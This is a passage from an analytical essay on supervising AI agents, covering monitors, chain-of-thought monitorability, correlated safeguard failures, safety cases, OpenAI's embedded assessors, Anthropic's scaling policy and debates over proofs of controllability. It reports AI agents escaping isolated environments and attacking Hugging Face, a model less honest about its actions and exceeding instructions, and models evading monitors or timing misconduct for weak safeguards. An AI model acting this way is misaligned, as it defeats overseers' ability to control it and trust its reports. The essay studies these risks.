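Supervision works only if somebody notices a bad act and stops it before it does damage. G can detect a wrong address mechanically, before the message leaves. A supervisor has to understand a contract to recognise that it is misleading. This depends on judgement, so there is no proof that a supervisor will succeed, but the company can stage bad acts and count how many the supervisor catches.

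The behaviour behind the July attack had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, so there was a good deal of time to react. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better detection would not have helped with warnings that someone had already seen and ignored.

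OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

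When OpenAI replayed the July incident, its new monitoring system could have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the attack reached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. A real incident in September is better evidence, because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July. In September, a model reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That response is quick for an attack that takes days, but far too slow to stop a model from emailing out payroll data.

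Supervision also has to cover everything the agents do. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that outside testers found several gaps and that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the relevant internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. It adds that METR hadn't checked OpenAI's claim to have fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards. If bad acts were equally common in eligible and ineligible traffic, a monitor that caught 99 per cent of those in the eligible traffic would have missed between 7 and 26 per cent of all bad acts. OpenAI later said that it monitors all the internal traffic of its coding agents.

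Like other tests, tests of supervision cover only the situations that people think of. OpenAI's July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model that worked on tasks for long periods. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests.

### When the reasoning gets harder to read

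Much of this supervision relies on the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. A model that plans to cheat is much easier to catch if it writes the plan down. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, in September 2026. According to The Stack, the accompanying documentation reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning compared with earlier models. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that evidence for the model's ability to evade monitoring came largely from tests in which researchers had told it to do so. It also states that the model was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

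The second qualification is good news about alignment, but it doesn't help an argument based on control, which is supposed to hold even if the model tries to misbehave. A model can become better behaved and harder to supervise at the same time. The company would then depend more on the model's good behaviour, even though control was meant to remove that dependence.

Training can damage monitorability too. If the program that scores a model's work also sees its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI once accidentally gave a scoring program access to a model's reasoning and investigated the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Outside review like this can correct a developer's reading of the evidence, but it can't make that evidence a proof.

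### Three safeguards that each fail 1 per cent of the time

Developers combine such claims in a safety case, a kind of structured argument that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

For the office agent, the main claim might be that it won't send the payroll to a stranger this year. More specific claims about the agent's abilities, surroundings and supervision would support it, each with its own evidence and assumptions. A reader could then see which test result supports which claim, and how an error in any of them would affect the conclusion.

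Suppose there are three safeguards, and any one of them is enough to stop a leak. Each fails in 1 per cent of attempts. The chance that all three fail together depends on how their failures are related:

| Relation between the failures | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause | About 1 in 1,000 |
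| All failures come from one shared cause | 1 in 100 |

In the middle row, the shared cause occurs in 0.1 per cent of attempts and disables everything at once. The remaining failures are independent and coincide less than once in a million attempts, so they hardly matter. If an agent made 10,000 attempts, the company should expect about 0.01 leaks in the first row, 10 in the second and 100 in the third.

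The company can't determine which row it is in by testing the safeguards separately. By the rule of three, 300 clean tests of each safeguard, or 900 in total, would support a failure rate of at most 1 per cent for each. To support a failure rate of one in a million for the whole system without assuming independence, the company would need about three million attempts, with at least one safeguard working in every one. It can instead inspect the design for shared causes of failure, but it might overlook one.

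A shared cause can be ordinary, such as an error in software that two safeguards use, or an administrator who can switch off all three. Supervision by AI adds another, because a monitor built from the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots. Cam suggests in a forum comment (*Cam's Shortform*) that developers be required to include monitors from other companies. That should help, although models from different companies may still make similar mistakes.

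Two parts of a safety case can also rely on the same evidence. METR's judgement that GPT-5 wasn't hiding abilities relied partly on the model's written reasoning, and much of the supervision of later models relies on written reasoning too. If that reasoning becomes misleading, it weakens both the supervision and the evidence that a model is unable to cause serious harm, even if the safety case counts them as separate supports.

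The most important shared cause is probably the agent's ability. A more capable agent is better at finding flaws in its surroundings, and its work is harder for a supervisor to understand. Suppose a new version of the agent raises the failure rate of each of the three safeguards from 1 to 10 per cent. Even if the failures stay independent, the chance that all three fail rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. A capable agent might also wait to act until it had reason to think all three were weak, and failure rates measured on ordinary attempts would then be far too low.

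David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants AI laboratories to copy the backup systems of nuclear power plants and airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Backups are worth having even if they aren't fully independent, but an AI system, unlike a reactor, can get better at defeating them each time its developer upgrades it.

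### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

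The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under these guidelines developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model.

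There are also rules for the people in charge. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. This last rule addresses one of July's problems, because the run can pause without anyone taking the warning seriously.

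In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the guidelines a good list and far better than current practice, but he doesn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about their reliance on listing risks, and he would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting such attempts would help with the calculation above, because those that only one of three safeguards stopped are the best available evidence of how often safeguards fail together.

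By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before public release. The process can reject a model, since OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Mowshowitz, was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions.

During training, OpenAI's argument relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment. Once people use the model for real work, the model needs wider access, and the argument gives more weight to alignment and to controls in the surrounding system. A safety case for a deployed agent therefore depends partly on the claim that the model is aligned, which control strategies were supposed to avoid relying on.

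### Who checks the safety case?

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to limit their independent analysis of the July attack to the events of 7 to 13 July, but the behaviour had begun in May.

In November OpenAI went further and announced "embedded assessors" from four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

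- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests don't bring out such subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the last of these is a claim about control. The other three are evidence about what the models are inclined to do. The second and third also depend on how good the detection is, since a record with no attempts is weak evidence if monitors can't recognise subversion.

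Critics say that the assessors have much less access than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the founder of another safety group, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz's most serious objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Several claims in a safety case are about whether the developer follows its practices, such as the claim that someone reads the alerts.

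OpenAI now treats the claim that developers can supervise their models as the one most likely to fail. It has proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each agreed level of capability, as the Greek site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for the first level would focus on how well the model can be monitored, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, add that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

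## Should development wait for a proof?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would set a much stricter condition than the safeguards OpenAI proposes. He thinks nobody should build advanced AI without a proof that people can control it. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he pointed out that nobody had published such a proof, or even a rigorous argument that the problem has a solution. He also doubts that anyone will, because any person or program that checks a system can make mistakes and therefore needs a checker too, and so on without end.

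This regress is real, but it applies just as much to bridges, vaccines and published mathematics. If we built only things that were certain to be safe, we would build almost nothing. A defender of Yampolskiy's view can answer that a collapsing bridge doesn't kill everyone, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence might. I think that's a good answer, but it depends on how much is at stake and how much risk to accept, and unverifiability alone doesn't settle either question.

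The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants development stopped until alignment is solved. Its researchers spent years on the Löbian obstacle, but their own texts suggest that they want understanding rather than a proof. Soares and Fallenstein asked for understanding in the 2014 agenda that MIRI published. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky says explicitly that he isn't talking about provable alignment, or about certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. He would accept an AI that could carry out a task decisive for humanity's survival even if it had a slightly less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks current methods fall short even of that. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise limits the prediction in its title to AI built with anything like present techniques and understanding.

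So a theorem that ruled out proofs of alignment wouldn't refute MIRI's position. A better objection is that there is no clear test for sufficient understanding. A program can check whether a proof is complete, but experts could disagree for decades about whether they understand a system well enough. Some of that understanding may also require studying more capable systems, which a halt would prevent anyone from building.

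Tegmark and Omohundro would let developers build whatever they can prove safe. How long a proof takes depends on the requirement. The company could start using its office agent as soon as it had checked the short proof about the gateway, while an agent that must "do what its owners intend" would have to wait until somebody had written down what that means. The rule would push developers towards systems with narrow requirements. That would probably make AI safer, except against harms the requirements don't cover.

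### When waiting means never

Suppose a government will allow an AI system only when someone has proved, in the formal system F, that the AI never harms anyone. If no such proof exists, the government will never allow the AI, however much other evidence accumulates. It may also never learn that no proof exists, because even after ten years of failed searching, there could still be a very long proof that nobody has found.

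A permanent ban may be the right policy for some systems. But its supporters should argue that the danger outweighs the benefits, rather than present the ban as a delay.

Governments could instead set an upper limit on risk, or require a safety case that independent reviewers accept:

| Rule | Developers may proceed when | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Someone has proved that the system meets its specification | There may be no proof, and the specification may leave out serious harms |
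| Limit on risk | The estimated chance of disaster is below a stated figure | Estimates for very rare disasters rely on assumptions that nobody can test |
| Reviewed safety case | Independent reviewers find the argument for safety convincing | Reviewers can be wrong, or depend on the developer for their information |

Yao describes how other dangerous industries set limits on risk. If an accident would kill N people, its frequency F has to satisfy

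*F × N^α ≤ k*

where k is a constant and α is at least 1. Suppose a society sets α at 1 and k at 0.01 deaths per year. It then tolerates an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years, and one that kills all 8 billion people alive once in 800 billion years. No test could show that a developer had met the second limit, so a limit this strict could also amount to "never". The difference is that people can choose a looser limit, whereas they can't choose to make an unprovable statement provable.

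A safety case can include proofs where they exist and test results where they don't. This flexibility makes safety cases practical, but it also means two panels of reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose a developer has a system that would help hospitals catch wrong doses and save 20 lives a year. It has a 4 per cent chance of containing a hidden fault that will one day kill 1,000 patients. Another year of checks would cut that chance to 1 per cent, but checks after that would not lower it further. Nobody can prove that the fault is absent. A rival's system would save just as many lives but has an 8 per cent chance of containing the fault.

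| Decision | Deaths from delay | Expected deaths from the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Check for a year, then start | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Wait ten years for a proof | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Pause, while the hospitals buy the rival's system and keep it | 0 | 80 | 80 |

If the rival isn't selling yet, the best choice is to check for a year, because the checks prevent 30 expected deaths and the system would save only 20 lives in that time. If the system would save 50 lives a year instead, the developer should start now.

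The choice also depends on how much risk the authorities accept. A regulator with a limit of 5 per cent would let the developer start today, and one with a limit of 2 per cent would require the year of checks. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, the hospitals would never get the system, even though using it after a year of checks is better than never using it. A panel reviewing a safety case could weigh the delay against the risk, but only if its instructions allowed it to count the patients who die during the delay.

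Nobody knows the numbers for advanced AI, and the worst outcome is much worse. Suppose a year's delay would lead to a million deaths because cures arrive later, and a failure would kill all 8 billion people. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of failure by more than 1 in 8,000, even without counting future generations. People who think extinction is a serious risk therefore have a strong reason to favour delay, whether or not alignment turns out to be provable. But the delay has to make the system safer, and it does little good if somebody else builds a more dangerous one in the meantime.

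### Why Anthropic won't promise to pause alone

In the last row of the table, the cautious developer makes things worse by stopping. Anthropic used much the same argument in 2026, when it rewrote its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company, whatever other companies did, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

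Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

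The recommendations ask developers for a "strong argument", not a proof, that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. A developer should make this argument at each of four levels of danger, and ideally an outside body would judge whether it is adequate. One level covers AI that could sabotage its developer's work, for instance by manipulating how its successors are trained. An early argument might rely mostly on what the AI can't do. As that claim becomes harder to defend, developers would add restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the AI isn't inclined to deceive people.

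Another level covers AI that could make two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. By then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the safety argument, so Anthropic wants developers to consider carefully whether an AI has manipulated the evidence. Reviewers would face the verifier's problem in practice because they would depend partly on the systems they were reviewing.

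Even deciding whether a model has reached a given level is difficult. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI research threshold then in force. But it added that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic states its own plans as public goals. GovAI, an AI governance research group, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these aren't hard commitments, although Anthropic says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. He writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that it is built around flexibility.

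I find Anthropic's argument reasonable, but it relies on the assumption that a pause wouldn't persuade anyone else to pause. Anthropic reports a little evidence against this: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of it publishing its first policy in 2023. But a company gives up much less by writing a framework than by stopping work, so this doesn't show that they would have followed a pause.

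Anthropic has also made some commitments meant to keep it in line with the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. Someone would then have to verify what those developers were doing, which may be hard but is a more familiar task than verifying a superintelligence.

In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching its planned research projects on unusually strong security and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. It also added a sentence to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of its directors, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. The policy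 had reached version 3.4 by July.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and international cooperation. Employees also called for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Neither proposal makes progress conditional on a proof.

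Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI promised to match it. OpenAI's embedded assessors are the most concrete result so far. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but coordination requires other companies to take part. In the hospital example, the year of checks is the best choice only if the rival also waits.

### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

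Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues would continue development without waiting for a proof. Because they consider perfect alignment impossible, they want many AI systems with different goals to compete and cooperate. According to King's College London, if one system became harmful, the others could counterbalance it.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested the idea in debates about questions such as how to stop the exploitation of the Earth's resources, even if that required radical changes to civilisation. In one set of debates, a human expert tried to provoke commercial models such as ChatGPT into abandoning human-centred values. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, tried to provoke other open models. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments from ten debates.

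The commercial models rarely changed their opinions, and their comments formed at most five clusters of similar meaning. The open models changed more often and formed more than 12 clusters. The researchers conclude that the open models made up a more resilient ecosystem, less likely to converge on a single harmful view.

I don't think the experiments support this. They measured how varied the AIs' opinions were, and none of the reported results shows a group of AIs stopping one that was doing harm. According to the preprint by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, two of the ordinary open models also frequently sided with the provocateurs, whose proposals included letting AI govern people to protect the environment. A company would have reason to worry if a malicious agent could easily win over its other agents.

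The comparison has other weaknesses. The open models faced two AI provocateurs and the commercial ones faced a single human, so the difference may not come from the models. The measure of opinion is also rough. Changes in meaning count for 40 per cent of the score, while changes in emotional tone and text complexity count for 30 per cent each. An agent that expressed the same view more cheerfully and at greater length could therefore seem to have a less stable opinion.

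King's College London adds that the commercial models' stubbornness would make them harder to correct if they were already misaligned. That is plausible, but the human in these debates was trying to push the models away from human values. Nobody tested how hard it would be to correct a misaligned commercial model.

The preprint also gives a theoretical argument that, if the agents have unrelated objectives, the probability that all of them become harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. Suppose each of ten independent agents has a 10 per cent chance of becoming harmful. The chance that all ten do is 1 in 10 billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If one agent can do irreversible damage on its own, adding agents increases the risk unless the others notice and stop it in time.

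The agents may not be independent either. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gave similar answers partly because their training data has similar biases. So ten models could fail together, just as three safeguards can. Monitors from several developers might still help, but a company that used them would be relying on supervision rather than on a balance of power among AIs.

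### What would an accepted impossibility proof change?

Some people who want AI development to slow down hope that a proof of impossibility would change the politics. One of them has proposed a $10 million prize for a proof that nobody can guarantee the alignment of increasingly intelligent systems. The proposal draws on the Manhattan Project, whose scientists calculated that an atomic explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. If they had found that it would, governments would have had an unmistakable reason to stop. With a similar result about AI, a senator could ask a chief executive why the company was building something that nobody could ever guarantee was under human control.

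The chief executive would dispute the assumptions, and might say, "Our system doesn't modify itself without limit, so your theorem doesn't apply." On the evidence so far, the executive would often be right, because most of the theorems concern a verifier that has to handle every program. To rule out this objection, a theorem would have to show that nobody can prove any useful system safe. That is already false for the address rule, because the gateway can be proved to follow it. For "remains under human control", somebody would first have to define the requirement in terms that both the senator and the executive accept.

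The executive could also accept the theorem and still claim to be 99.9 per cent confident. The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that this figure is too high, or that a 1 in 1,000 risk is too much to impose on everyone. The senator would need separate arguments for both. And if governments already agreed that no one may build such a system without a proof, those who want to stop development would have won most of the argument before the theorem was proved.

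Economists have had a similar experience. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, supply can equal demand in every market at once. Because those conditions are so unrealistic, some people concluded that markets are a poor guide to policy, while others took the theorem as support for markets.

People who believe perfect alignment is impossible already disagree about what to do. Yampolskiy wants developers to stop, Haider would accept a small error rate, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want a greater variety of AIs. A prize might still be worth offering, particularly if it also rewarded proofs that alignment is possible, because contestants would have to produce precise definitions that other researchers could use.

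An accepted impossibility proof would make it harder for a developer to promise that its systems will always be safe. But Anthropic already says it can't guarantee the safety of AI advanced enough to automate research, and it continues to develop more capable models. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to tighten its procedures.
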